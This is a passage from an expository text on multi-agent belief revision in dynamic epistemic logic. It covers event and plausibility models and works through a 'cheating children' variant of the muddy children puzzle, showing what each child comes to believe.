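Both event-model operators also break introspection. Ann's arrows from the event she believes occurred lead to the event in which nothing happens, so she believes the news and also believes that she still has her old beliefs, which violates KD45. An arrow from her event back to itself would repair this. In the mixed operator, the other agents have no arrows from Ann's event, so she believes that everyone else's beliefs are contradictory. The third operator corrects this.

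Thielscher and Son suggest that an operator may need an ordering of Kripke models to satisfy all the postulates for repeated revision. Plausibility models already contain an ordering of worlds, which Thielscher and Son's agents lack. With such an ordering, the priority rule handles the private case. Suppose Ann has her usual ranking (red, white, blue), and someone tells her privately and reliably that the card is not red. Bob cannot tell this event from one in which nothing happens, and he finds it more plausible that nothing happened. Ann now believes that the card is white. Bob still believes that it is blue and that Ann is convinced it is red, and nobody's beliefs become contradictory.

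### The cheating children

So far, the surprising information concerned the facts, but it can also concern what other agents know. *The Algebra of Multi-Agent Dynamic Belief Revision* (Baltag and Sadrzadeh, 2005) analyses an example of this, a variant of the muddy children puzzle. Of four children, the first three have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others but not itself. Their father announces that at least one of them is dirty, and then asks repeatedly whether any child knows that it is dirty.

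If only one child were dirty, it would see no mud on the others and know at once that it was dirty. If two were dirty, each would see one dirty child and, when that child did not know in the first round, conclude that it was dirty too. With three dirty children, nobody knows in the first two rounds, and all three know in the third.

In the variant, children 2 and 3 cheat. After the first round, they secretly tell each other that they are dirty, so in the second round they both say that they know. This affects the two honest children differently:

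- Child 1 sees two dirty children. If she were clean, they would be the only two, and both would know by the second round. She wrongly concludes that she is clean.
- Child 4 sees three dirty children, so he believes that there are three or four. In neither case could children 2 and 3 know so early.

With an ordinary update, child 4 loses all his arrows and believes everything. Baltag and Sadrzadeh use an algebra in which each agent has a theory of the situation and a theory of the event taking place. After the event, the agent revises its old theory of the situation by its theory of the event. If the two are compatible, this is an ordinary update. Otherwise, the result must be a consistent theory of a situation that the event could have produced. Child 4's beliefs therefore stay consistent, and he can form a new hypothesis about what the situation was before the answers.

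The axioms guarantee that some such hypothesis exists, but they do not determine which one. Child 4 may conclude that the others cheated, or that child 1 is clean, even though he can see the mud.

Plausibility models can rule out the second answer because they separate what he knows from what he believes. Suppose all the children know what they see. Suppose they also think it possible that children 2 and 3 exchanged a message, but more plausible that nothing happened.

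| Child | Possible before the second round | Possible after it | What the child believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 are dirty, or 1, 2 and 3 are; with or without cheating | 2 and 3 are dirty, with or without cheating; or 1, 2 and 3 are dirty, with cheating | She is clean, and nobody cheated |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 are dirty, or all four are; with or without cheating | 1, 2 and 3 are dirty, or all four are; with cheating | Children 2 and 3 cheated; he has no view on whether he is dirty |

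Child 1 still wrongly believes that she is clean, but she does not count this as knowledge, because she cannot rule out that the others cheated. Child 4 discovers the deception, but only because the model included the secret message from the start. Otherwise, the second round would have left him with no possible worlds, and no ranking could have helped him.
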